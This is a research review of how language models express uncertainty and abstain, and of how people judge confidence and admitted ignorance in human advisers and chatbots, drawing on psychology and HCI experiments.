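Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so declining one indicates a gap in the model's knowledge. Users also ask questions that have no proper answer, or that can't be answered without more information. *AbstentionBench* gathers such questions from 20 datasets. Some have answers that nobody knows, some leave out a necessary detail or rest on a false premise, and others depend on opinion or outdated information.

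In the test's June 2025 results, which covered 20 leading models, larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. These models are now more than a year old, and AA-Omniscience scores have risen since then, so their successors may do better. The higher scores don't prove that they do, because recognising an impossible question and recognising a gap in one's knowledge may be different skills.

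*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) may explain the reasoning models' failure. It reports that the models register internally whether a problem can be solved but don't abstain when it can't. If that is right, they have some of the knowledge that the second premise requires but fail to act on it.

Kalai and colleagues reprint older OpenAI measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that are consistent with this. After GPT-4's initial training on text, the probabilities it gave to its answers matched how often they were right. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the replies they prefer. So the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant can make its probabilities a less accurate guide to whether its answers are right.

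### Whether the hedge means anything

A sceptic might say that humble phrases are weak evidence of competence, since a developer can train a model to write "I may be wrong" without giving it any sense of when it is wrong. On a test like AA-Omniscience, a system that says "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly misses a point. But hedging doesn't change the score, because the grader counts a reply as not attempted only if it gives no answer, and marks a hedged answer right or wrong like any other.

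A hedge is informative when it marks the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose System A still answers all 100 questions but adds "I'm not sure" to 25 of its answers. If it picks them at random, about 7 or 8 of the 25 will be wrong, the same proportion as in the rest, and the user learns nothing from the phrase. If it picks the 25 that System B would have declined, 21 of them will be wrong, and only 9 of the remaining 75. The user is then as well protected as with System B and also gets the 4 right answers that B withheld. The same words can therefore be worthless from one system and very useful from another, and a user cannot tell which from a single reply.

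Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested whether models hedge more when their answers are wrong. They had people rate how confident thousands of phrases sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100, and used the ratings to build a program that converts a hedge into a number. They then compared these numbers with whether the answers were right. One of their measures is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means that every right answer sounds more confident than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

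Most models were poor at signalling which answers were reliable when simply asked a question. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.47, so its wording carried practically no information about which answers were right. An instruction to hedge when unsure raised this to 0.56. When Tao and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number, it scored 0.73, and when they checked whether several sampled answers agreed in meaning, the score was 0.78. The model's behaviour therefore contained a fair amount of information about its reliability, but very little of it appeared in the wording users ordinarily read.

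Another model, gpt-5-mini, did better, with 0.76 by default and 0.81 when told to hedge. Some of this may be due to abstentions, which the measure counts as zero confidence. Its wording was still badly calibrated. By default, the confidence its answers conveyed differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points, and telling it to hedge only reduced this to 34. Tao and colleagues also trained a smaller model to hedge well, and it improved on both measures. Humble wording can therefore be informative if developers work at it, but the models tested mostly didn't manage this unprompted.

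Models may use hedges consistently but in their own way, so that "perhaps" from a particular model always means it is 80% sure. A user could learn such a code. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models across 11 sets of questions. They told each model to hedge when uncertain, then asked it the same question repeatedly. They treated the share of new answers that didn't contradict the original as the model's internal confidence. For each hedge, they averaged the internal confidence of the sentences that contained it.

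The level of confidence behind each hedge was fairly stable within one set of questions but much less so from one set to another. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences to within 11 percentage points on the same kind of question, but the error grew to 26 points on a different kind. The averages for different hedges also fell within a narrow range.

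Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked their hedges came from sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between its rankings on different sets of questions was 0.88 with the unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Liu and Cohan found a similar drop for most of the models, but not all. Whether one of these models hedged is therefore probably more informative to users than which hedge it chose.

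A model can have high internal confidence in this sense and still be wrong, because it can repeat one false answer every time. But when a model's answer keeps changing, there is clear reason to doubt it. DeepSeek-V3 stated three different birthdays for Adam Kalai without qualification, so by this measure it had no confidence in any of them.

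## How people judge doubt in human advisers

People usually consult an adviser because they know less than the adviser does, so they find it hard to check the advice. But they can hear how sure the adviser sounds, and psychologists have studied for decades how people interpret this. Most of the experiments concern hedges. A smaller number concern people who say they don't know, and their results are more favourable to doubt.

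### The confidence heuristic

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the likelihood that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, so where the first might say 75%, the second might say 95%. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

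The later experiments suggested a reason. Students thought the overconfident adviser was more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment they also thought this adviser had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone used the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of assuming that a confident speaker is knowledgeable.

Trusting the more confident adviser is often a sensible rule of thumb. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that in many earlier studies, where advisers expressed the confidence they actually felt, the more confident ones were often more accurate. But an adviser can easily sound sure without feeling sure, and one who earns money whenever clients follow the advice has a reason to do so.

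Clients also care about what the adviser predicts. In *Examining the trade‐off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, Stavrova and Evans (2019) asked 144 Americans to imagine owning a clothing business and hiring two analysts, one 80% certain of his sales forecast and the other 76% certain. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 9, where 5 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the more certain analyst. The average was 6.6 when the more certain analyst predicted the larger rise in sales, but only 5.3 when he predicted the smaller one, a score not significantly different from no preference. The analysts differed by only four percentage points in certainty, and good news might not outweigh a larger gap. Still, a client who hopes to deduct her home office may well prefer an accountant who hesitantly says she can to one who is sure she can't.

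### When a confident adviser is wrong

Confident people can lose their advantage in credibility when they turn out to be wrong, as Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In one of their two experiments, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and the other hesitantly. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant one more credible, according to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. The confident witness's mistake had also shown that their certainty was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

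MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses and concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. They proposed that people initially assume a speaker is well calibrated, which gives confident speakers an advantage, and drop the assumption when they get evidence against it.

This doesn't fit easily with Price and Stone's results, because their students preferred the worse-calibrated adviser. Sah and colleagues suspected that the witnesses' errors had been easier to notice. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess, participants saw an estimate from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their own.

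Some participants had an adviser who was about 95% confident on average, and others had one who was about 30% confident. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by two to four ten-pound weight bands, and participants learned the true weight each time. Under these conditions, confidence helped accurate advisers, but participants gave confident, inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings.

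In a second study, Sah and colleagues withheld information about the advisers' accuracy or made participants pay for it. Confident advisers were now persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Greater confidence also made participants less interested in buying data on an adviser's past performance, which would have shown whether the adviser was overconfident.

Much everyday advice resembles the second study. The tax authority might not find an error in Ruth's return for years, if ever, and until it does, she has no reason to think less of whoever gave her the figure.

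### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

An adviser who says "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win" is expressing doubt about their own judgement. One who says "the home team has a 70% chance of winning" accepts that the team could lose, but sounds quite sure of the estimate. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) distinguished between these two kinds of uncertainty in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event and made their own forecast, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

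Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice. *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, a summary from the University of Chicago's business school, mentions as an exception that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". The word may have sounded hesitant to them because it gives so little information about the odds.

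Those studies mostly measured opinions of advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people acted on it. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn a bonus for accurate predictions, mostly about sport. Participants made a prediction and then saw an adviser's. For an American football game, everyone might see a best guess of 45 total points, and half would also be told there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether their own prediction or the adviser's would determine their bonus.

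In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The result held whether the advice was good or poor, and whether or not people knew the adviser's record. It doesn't necessarily mean they thought the adviser was more competent. Someone who had guessed 70 points might follow the advice only because the range showed that 70 was implausible.

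Psychologists distinguish epistemic doubt, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatory doubt, which comes from chance. Doubt about a tossed coin is aleatory while the coin is in the air. Nobody can predict the result with better than 50% accuracy, so admitting doubt does not count against a forecaster. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the doubt is epistemic, because anyone who looked would know the answer.

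Speakers can use "I" or "it" to signal whether their doubt comes from themselves or from the situation. In Løhre and Teigen's *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, 259 people read about leaders choosing between two options, such as innovation projects. Some leaders said "I am quite uncertain which option has the greater promise", and others said "It is quite uncertain". Participants rated the second group as much more competent, by 0.97 standard deviations, which is a large difference by the standards of psychology. The wording made little difference when leaders said they were certain. Uncertain leaders still scored lower overall than certain ones.

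In a second experiment, with 221 people, some leaders gathered more information instead of choosing at once. Participants rated these leaders as more competent than those who chose. In this experiment, the source of the doubt made no clear difference to the ratings. Participants also thought that personal doubt was more likely to shrink with further information, which would make it a good reason to wait. When asked directly, most said they preferred leaders to report their doubts honestly, but a large minority wanted them to appear certain.

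An adviser who doesn't mention confidence can sound very sure. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, ran nine studies with 2,784 participants and found that people often trusted a plain statement more than the same statement with a claim of certainty. In one study, two men in a pub each gave the distance to a different town. One said it was 50 miles, and the other said he was certain it was 50 miles. Fifty-eight percent of participants thought the first man sounded more confident. People seldom say they are certain unless there is some question about it, so the claim can raise doubt.

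### Whether experts gain by voicing doubt

Listeners may interpret doubt differently when they know the speaker is an expert. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, gave consumers persuasive messages, including a restaurant recommendation, from sources whose expertise and certainty varied. Across three experiments, non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, and experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty. Karmarkar and Tormala suggested that people pay more attention to a message when the speaker's level of confidence surprises them. Tormala told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) that the experts gained by expressing "minor doubts", so the finding does not extend to experts who say they don't know the answer at all.

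This finding, which is popular with people who advise experts to be humble, has not held up well. Løhre and colleagues repeated the restaurant experiment in 2024 with 1,018 participants, and FORRT, which tracks replications of published research, lists theirs as a failure. Experts were 0.28 standard deviations more persuasive when they expressed certainty. Non-experts were also slightly more persuasive when they did, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Both results point towards the confidence heuristic, and the replication deserves more weight than the original experiment because its sample was larger.

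The effect of doubt may depend on the listener. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

People who did poorly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did well tended to see moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the outcome itself seemed nearly certain. They were apparently comparing the forecaster's confidence with how predictable the event was. Enjoying hard thinking is a separate trait, and in Price and Stone's third experiment, students who scored higher on a measure of it, "need for cognition", preferred the overconfident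 adviser more strongly.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. A forecaster could even seem more expert with lower average confidence, as long as her confidence varied more between predictions. The inference is reasonable because a person who is 90% sure about one match and 55% sure about another appears to be distinguishing between them.

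Many people don't associate expertise with humility. In *How Humility Can Restore Trust in Expertise*, published by the French business school emlyon, Keating and Walker report that most of their respondents defined expertise by exceptional knowledge, and only a small portion linked it to recognising the limits of one's knowledge. In two experiments, managers watched a short video and then imagined an expert colleague or job candidate who was open about their limitations. Those shown a video on the virtues of humble experts rated this person as more of an expert than those shown one about confident experts or negotiation. The humility video had just told managers what to value, so the result shows that this belief can be taught, at least briefly, and that many managers didn't already hold it.

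### Virtuous ignorance

These advisers all gave some kind of answer or recommendation, but in *The better part of not knowing*, Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015) studied advisers who gave none. They called admitting that one cannot know something for certain "virtuous ignorance", and asked when people take such an admission as evidence of expertise.

Their first experiment involved more than 100 children, from kindergarten to sixth grade, and 53 adults. Participants saw 16 questions, each with replies from two people who claimed to be experts. Half the questions had an answer that someone could find out, such as the number of keys on a piano. The rest were about numbers that nobody could know, such as the number of leaves in Yellowstone National Park. One expert always gave an exact number. The other always replied, "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely."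 Participants had to pick the better expert.

When the answer was knowable, every age group strongly favoured the expert who gave the number, who received about 90% of choices overall. When it was unknowable, the results depended on age:

| Group | Average age | Chose the expert who said "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5½ | 28% |
| First grade | 6½ | 27% |
| Second and third grade | 8 | 47% |
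| Fourth to sixth grade | 10½ | 74% |
| Adults | 38½ | 90% |

Adults and children older than about nine switched experts according to the question, while 5- to 7-year-olds favoured the confident one throughout. In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues (2025) review this work and report that the 2016 journal version added unanswerable questions about the future, and that the change again appeared at around nine.

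Kominsky and colleagues also tested whether young children realise that nobody could count the leaves. They asked 55 more children and 40 adults how hard it would be to find each answer, then had them choose between experts on closely related questions. On a scale of about 1 to 900, even 5- and 6-year-olds rated the unknowable answers as harder to find (557) than the knowable ones (371). Yet they chose the expert who said "I don't know" only 24% of the time, compared with 43% for 7- and 8-year-olds and 83% for adults. Age predicted these choices, but the children's difficulty ratings did not.

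Kominsky and colleagues think that younger children have the relevant knowledge but can't yet use it to resist a confident speaker. They cite an earlier study of confidence and past errors, in which adults under heavy mental load judged speakers much as children did. If that extends to virtuous ignorance, a tired or hurried adult may also wrongly trust a speaker who gives an exact number.

Children have difficulty with only some kinds of calibration. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue to their credibility* reports that by about five, they consider whether someone's past confidence was justified when judging who is smarter. It also raises a problem with making people choose between two speakers. Adults who picked the expert who admitted ignorance might have admired the admission, or they might have thought little of it and merely rejected the speaker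 who claimed to have counted every leaf.

A more important limitation for the claim that admitting ignorance looks intelligent is that the virtuously ignorant expert always explained that the question had no precise answer, rather than just saying "I don't know." Kominsky and colleagues did not test that phrase alone, and say it would be somewhat surprising if someone who gave no further information seemed like an expert. Without an explanation, a listener can't tell whether the person never learned the answer or nobody could know it.

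People also seem to expect experts to be informative. *The Quantity-Competence Presumption* describes an experiment in which children heard one character speak only tautologies, which are true by definition and so uninformative, and another make informative statements that the children couldn't check. The children consistently preferred to learn from the second character, and by the age of five they did so on every measure, even though the first was certain to be right. Someone who avoids error by saying nothing useful may look ignorant for the same reason.

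### Why the same words can count for or against an adviser

The switch in adults' choices is what one would expect from people who ask how often experts and non-experts would give each reply. Suppose that Ruth meets a man who says he is a tax expert, and she thinks there is an even chance that he is. She asks him a question and he says he doesn't know. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

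odds of expertise afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of experts who decline ÷ share of non-experts who decline).

The odds beforehand are 1 to 1. If she has asked what the top rate of income tax will be in 30 years, nobody can know, and most experts would say so. Many non-experts would guess. If she has asked for this year's top rate, nearly all experts would know it, while many non-experts would have to admit they don't. With invented figures for how often each group declines, her conclusions would be:

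| | Rate in 30 years (unknowable) | Rate this year (knowable) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who decline | 90% | 5% |
| Non-experts who decline | 30% | 40% |
| Chance he is an expert if he declines | 75% | about 11% |
| Chance he is an expert if he answers | 12.5% | about 61% |

Experts decline to answer the unknowable question three times as often as non-experts (90 ÷ 30), so declining moves the odds that an adviser is an expert from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. Non-experts decline the knowable question eight times as often as experts (40 ÷ 5), so declining that one lowers the odds to 1 to 8, or about 11%. A confident answer to the knowable question changes the adviser's chance of being an expert much less, from 50% to 61%, because many non-experts can answer it too.

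Ruth often won't be sure whether her question can be answered. With these figures, declining helps his reputation only if she thinks there is at least a 37% chance that it can't. An explanation can therefore help him a lot, because if he convinces her that nobody could know the answer, she will think better of him for declining. Adults can also misjudge experts when they don't realise that a question is unanswerable. Kominsky and colleagues give the example of a particle's exact position and velocity, which physics says nobody can know together. An adult who hasn't heard of this might well prefer the expert who gives both.

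A good reputation offers some protection to an expert who can't answer. If Ruth had begun 90% sure that the man was an expert, his failure to name this year's rate would leave her about 53% sure, still slightly inclined to believe in him. But these figures depend on how impostors behave. If impostors learned that "nobody can know that" sounds impressive, and said it in response to unanswerable questions as often as experts do, Ruth could no longer use it to tell them apart.

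### What may not carry over to machines

Some of this evidence already involves simple machines. In ten of Gaertig and Simmons's 12 studies of ranges, participants believed that the advice came from a statistical model, and a range generally made them more willing to follow it. But a statistical forecasting model is unlike a chatbot that converses about anything, and people may expect a forecast to come with a margin of error.

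The confidence heuristic depends on experience with human speakers, who usually sound less sure when they know less. Chatbots don't reliably do this, as Tao and colleagues found when they compared models' wording with their accuracy. If people assume a chatbot is well calibrated, as they do with a witness, the assumption will often mislead them. They may also be slow to drop that assumption, since a chatbot's plain statements already sound confident and many users never find out which were false.

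People may also expect a computer to know more than a person. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues, who have repeated the virtuous ignorance experiment with smart speakers, cite evidence that some children think technological sources such as search engines know nearly everything. Adults can have higher expectations of a computer without believing that. Ruth wouldn't expect an accountant to remember every tax threshold, and might think well of one who said he would have to look it up. If a chatbot said it didn't know a threshold, she might wonder why it hadn't already looked it up.

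## When a system voices doubt about its answer

Suppose that Ruth's chatbot gives her 20 answers, 15 of them right, and she acts on them all. Then it starts hedging, and she acts on only 12. If 9 of those are right and 3 are wrong, she relies on the chatbot less, but a quarter of the advice she follows is still wrong. If all 12 are right, she has become better at choosing which answers to follow. In either case, she might think the chatbot more or less clever for admitting doubt, or her opinion of it might not change.

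Most experiments on hedging measure only some of its effects. A hedge may improve people's opinion of the system without making them less likely to follow its bad advice, or vice versa.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an early large experiment on this. In September 2023 they gave 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine, "AI System A", adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

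One group saw only answers without hedges. For a second group, the system began half its answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI, and all four groups could search the web.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
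| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but they answered more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges moved all three results in the same directions as first-person hedges did, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

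The system hedged at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether that particular answer was right. Hedging still led to more correct answers because the system was wrong half the time, and people did better when they looked elsewhere. In the first-person group, 34% searched the web after a hedged answer, compared with 23% after a plain one. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues suggested that the improvement came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. Checking, rather than the hedges themselves, helped people tell which answers to trust. If the system had been right 19 times out of 20, random hedges might only have wasted people's time or led them to reject some right answers.

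The group that saw impersonal hedges agreed with 85% of the plain answers and 71% of the hedged ones, a statistically significant difference. Yet its overall agreement was close to that of the group that saw no hedges. Perhaps when a system hedges some answers, people assume it is sure of the rest. A participant in the first-person group reasoned this way: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." If this explanation is right, hedging some answers makes the others more persuasive, including the wrong ones.

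People's willingness to use the system also fell significantly with first-person hedges but not with impersonal ones. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". As with the leaders who said "I am quite uncertain", the "I" may have made the doubt sound like a personal failing.

Kim and colleagues had also wondered whether "I'm not sure" would make the system seem more human, and so lead people to trust it too much, but the groups gave similar ratings for human-likeness. The researchers had taken their phrases from marketing research in which first-person hedges, such as "I feel like", were more persuasive than impersonal ones, such as "It feels like". In their experiment, first-person hedges tended to be less persuasive, so human-like wording doesn't necessarily have the same effect when a machine uses it.

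### The confidence that users supply themselves

When a system answers without saying how sure it is, users have to judge its confidence themselves. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, examined what people then assume. They preregistered the seven experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, so some of the data is older than the publication date suggests.

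In the first experiment, 113 people watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. They then rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. Participants believed some of the choices came from another person and others from a robot, but the same procedure generated both, with the same accuracy and speed. On average, they rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46. They also rated the robot as more trustworthy.

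People still thought the machine was more confident when Colombatto and Fleming called it a computer algorithm instead of a robot, and when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the task was to recognise emotions in photographs of faces. People may assume that machines are sure of facts and images but have less reason to be sure of feelings.

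The last experiment tested where the assumption comes from. Participants first watched two algorithms and learned after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Then both algorithms performed equally well, and participants no longer learned which choices were right. They still thought the algorithm with the better record was more confident.

This is the confidence heuristic in reverse, since people who believe the algorithm is capable come to see it as confident. The two effects could reinforce each other, because a system with a good reputation would sound sure even when it hadn't claimed to be, and would then seem to deserve its reputation. *Rel-A.I.*, a 2024 paper by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, had already found that people relied more on language models they perceived as competent. A hedge from a highly regarded chatbot may therefore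 do less to make people cautious than the same hedge from an unknown one, although neither paper tested this.

Agents also seemed more confident when they chose quickly, and this effect was stronger for the robot than for the person. A chatbot's speed may depend on the length of its answer or how busy the servers are, so users who take speed as a sign of confidence could easily be misled. But the agents that Colombatto and Fleming studied made choices without speaking, so the results describe what people assume before a system says anything about its doubts.

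*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence people had in those answers after reading the model's explanations. With the model's usual wording, people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations raised their confidence further without making the answers more accurate.

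For example, a model might give its answer a 60% chance of being right, then write three fluent paragraphs defending it that leave the reader 85% sure. The reader can't see the 60% and judges by the paragraphs. Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of a model's explanations to match its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between the readers' confidence and the model's, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

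This is stronger evidence than Kim's experiment that hedging can help people decide when to rely on a system, because the hedges were informative and people used them. The result depends on the model's internal confidence being a reasonable guide to its accuracy. It also concerns how people judged answers, so it doesn't show whether they thought the model more competent for admitting its doubts.

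### What a confidence label changes

Developers can also show doubt outside the answer, for example with a label reading "low confidence". In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such labels through interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with people in the United States who already used AI.

The May 2025 survey came closer to asking about doubt than Pew's questions did. It asked 1,000 users how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident in its response. For health advice, 79% considered it important, compared with 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial planning, 59% for everyday needs such as recipes, and 42% for games and entertainment.

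Many people who say they want to know about a chatbot's doubts seldom ask about them. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. They may have doubted that a chatbot could judge itself, or they may not have thought to ask.

All eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the proportion of the answer that was correct, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. Users could therefore see the same 85% label and differ on whether the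 answer needed checking.

In June 2025, 5,151 adults took part in the experiment. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half the versions of the answers were wrong. The wrong gardening answer recommended daily watering and direct sunlight, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

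Some participants saw the answer alone or with icons for its sources. Others saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence with sources. Warren and colleagues attached each confidence level to both right and wrong answers.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so signs of confidence had about the same small effect on people's ratings as whether the answer was true. Their effect did not detectably differ between correct and incorrect answers, which means they could make even a dangerous dose look slightly more reliable.

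Participants then learned whether the chatbot had been right. Their trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if it had and fell by 1.42 if it hadn't. The kind of indicator they had seen, or whether they had seen one at all, no longer made a detectable difference.

Trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, averaged over right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error more harshly because it breaks a promise. This fits what the interviewees predicted. One said he would "be very mad" if a high-confidence answer proved wrong, and would probably stop using AI.

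But people who saw high confidence generally had a better opinion of the chatbot to begin with, so the two groups could have ended up trusting it equally even though one group's opinion fell more. The larger fall therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot keeps a better reputation by hedging an error than by stating it confidently. Participants also didn't have to act on the answer, so the experiment measured their opinions of the chatbot and not their reliance on it.

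Users like Ruth, who may never learn whether an answer was right, are left with their first impression, which confidence labels do affect.

### Whether doubt looks weak or careful

A hedge is supposed to lower confidence in the answer it accompanies, just as a forecast of a 60% chance of rain should leave people less than certain of rain. A fall in confidence after a hedge therefore doesn't by itself show that hedging looks weak. Whether hedging looks weak or careful depends on whether people think less or more of the system itself.

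Kim and colleagues' ratings of trustworthiness come closest to measuring whether hedging makes a system look weak or especially careful. On this evidence it does neither, since neither kind of hedge significantly changed the average rating, which covered qualities such as the system's ability, integrity and goodwill towards users. But opposite changes could cancel out in that average, for example if "I'm not sure" made the system seem more honest but less able.

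The best evidence that voicing doubt comes across as weakness is that people were less willing to use the system. A person can believe that a search engine is honest about its limits and still prefer one that seems to have fewer. But the system in that experiment hedged half its answers, and people might react differently to one that expressed doubt once in twenty answers.

Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed saw doubt as a merit. One praised the honesty and effort behind low-confidence labels, taking them as a company's way of saying "we want to let you at least know we're trying". Another liked the idea that "the system can recognize" how accurate it was, which is very close to the popular view that knowing one's limits is a sign of intelligence. But the interviewees were reacting to designs and imagined situations, and none had just failed to get an answer they needed.

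Warren and colleagues' labels were as uninformative as Kim and colleagues' hedges, so the systems in these two large experiments had little chance to look careful. A participant who checked would have found that the system expressed doubt about some right answers and confidence in some wrong ones.

People may value confidence statements more when they are accurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied confidence scores in an AI system that advises people on decisions. Participants found the system more useful when its confidence matched its accuracy, but also when its confidence was high. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with a music recommender in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most. These results suggest that well-placed doubt can improve people's opinion of a system. They don't show that doubt makes it look more competent, because people can find a system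 useful and trustworthy without thinking it especially competent.

Confidence scores also led to errors in individual decisions. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study tended to accept wrong advice when the system's confidence was high and to reject right advice when it was low. Warren and colleagues cite a similar result, in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. In both cases, a signal of doubt changed how much people relied on the system but did not ensure that they rejected only wrong answers.

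### Asking a question before answering

A system can also fill a gap in its knowledge by asking the user. If Ruth asks about her home office, her chatbot could first ask whether she is employed or self-employed. A clarifying question shows that the system lacks information it needs, but the user still gets an answer, and the question doesn't cast doubt on it.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each ask an AI assistant for help with three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half the participants got a plan immediately. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant followed those preferences in its plan.

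Two of each participant's three plans contained a mistake that broke a requirement in the instructions. In one case, the instructions called for a new lock within a week. The assistant asked whether the participant wanted to fit the lock themselves or hire someone, then recommended a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find such mistakes by comparing the plan with the instructions, which stayed on the screen.

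| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a plan with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Clarifying questions made people rely on the assistant more, whereas hedges usually reduce reliance. But the questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty plans by similar amounts, so people were hardly any better at telling the two apart. They accepted correct plans 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with questions.

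Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a plan if the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% if it concerned another topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regarded a topic as settled once they had discussed it. On this account, people were less inclined to check the delivery date because the assistant had listened to their preference for fitting the lock themselves. People may also have read less critically because the plan matched their stated preference, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

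When the assistant asked questions, people felt better understood and were more satisfied, rating their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.9 without questions. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the assistant, how useful they found its plans, or how well they thought it could produce plans that reflected what they wanted. The last of these ratings is the closest to perceived competence. Its average was higher with questions (5.4 against 5.0), but the difference could be due to chance.

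When Zheng and colleagues asked people directly, 81% of those who had answered questions agreed that the questions made them trust the final response more, but the comparison between groups gives little support to this. People may misjudge what affects their trust, or they may have been thinking of the particular plan, which they were more willing to accept.

The assistant asked only about preferences, such as whether a person wanted to fit a lock themselves or have someone else do it. No system could know that in advance, so asking was not a sign of poor knowledge. If a chatbot had to ask Ruth for this year's tax threshold, it would be missing a fact it could have known, and she would have little reason to feel reassured.

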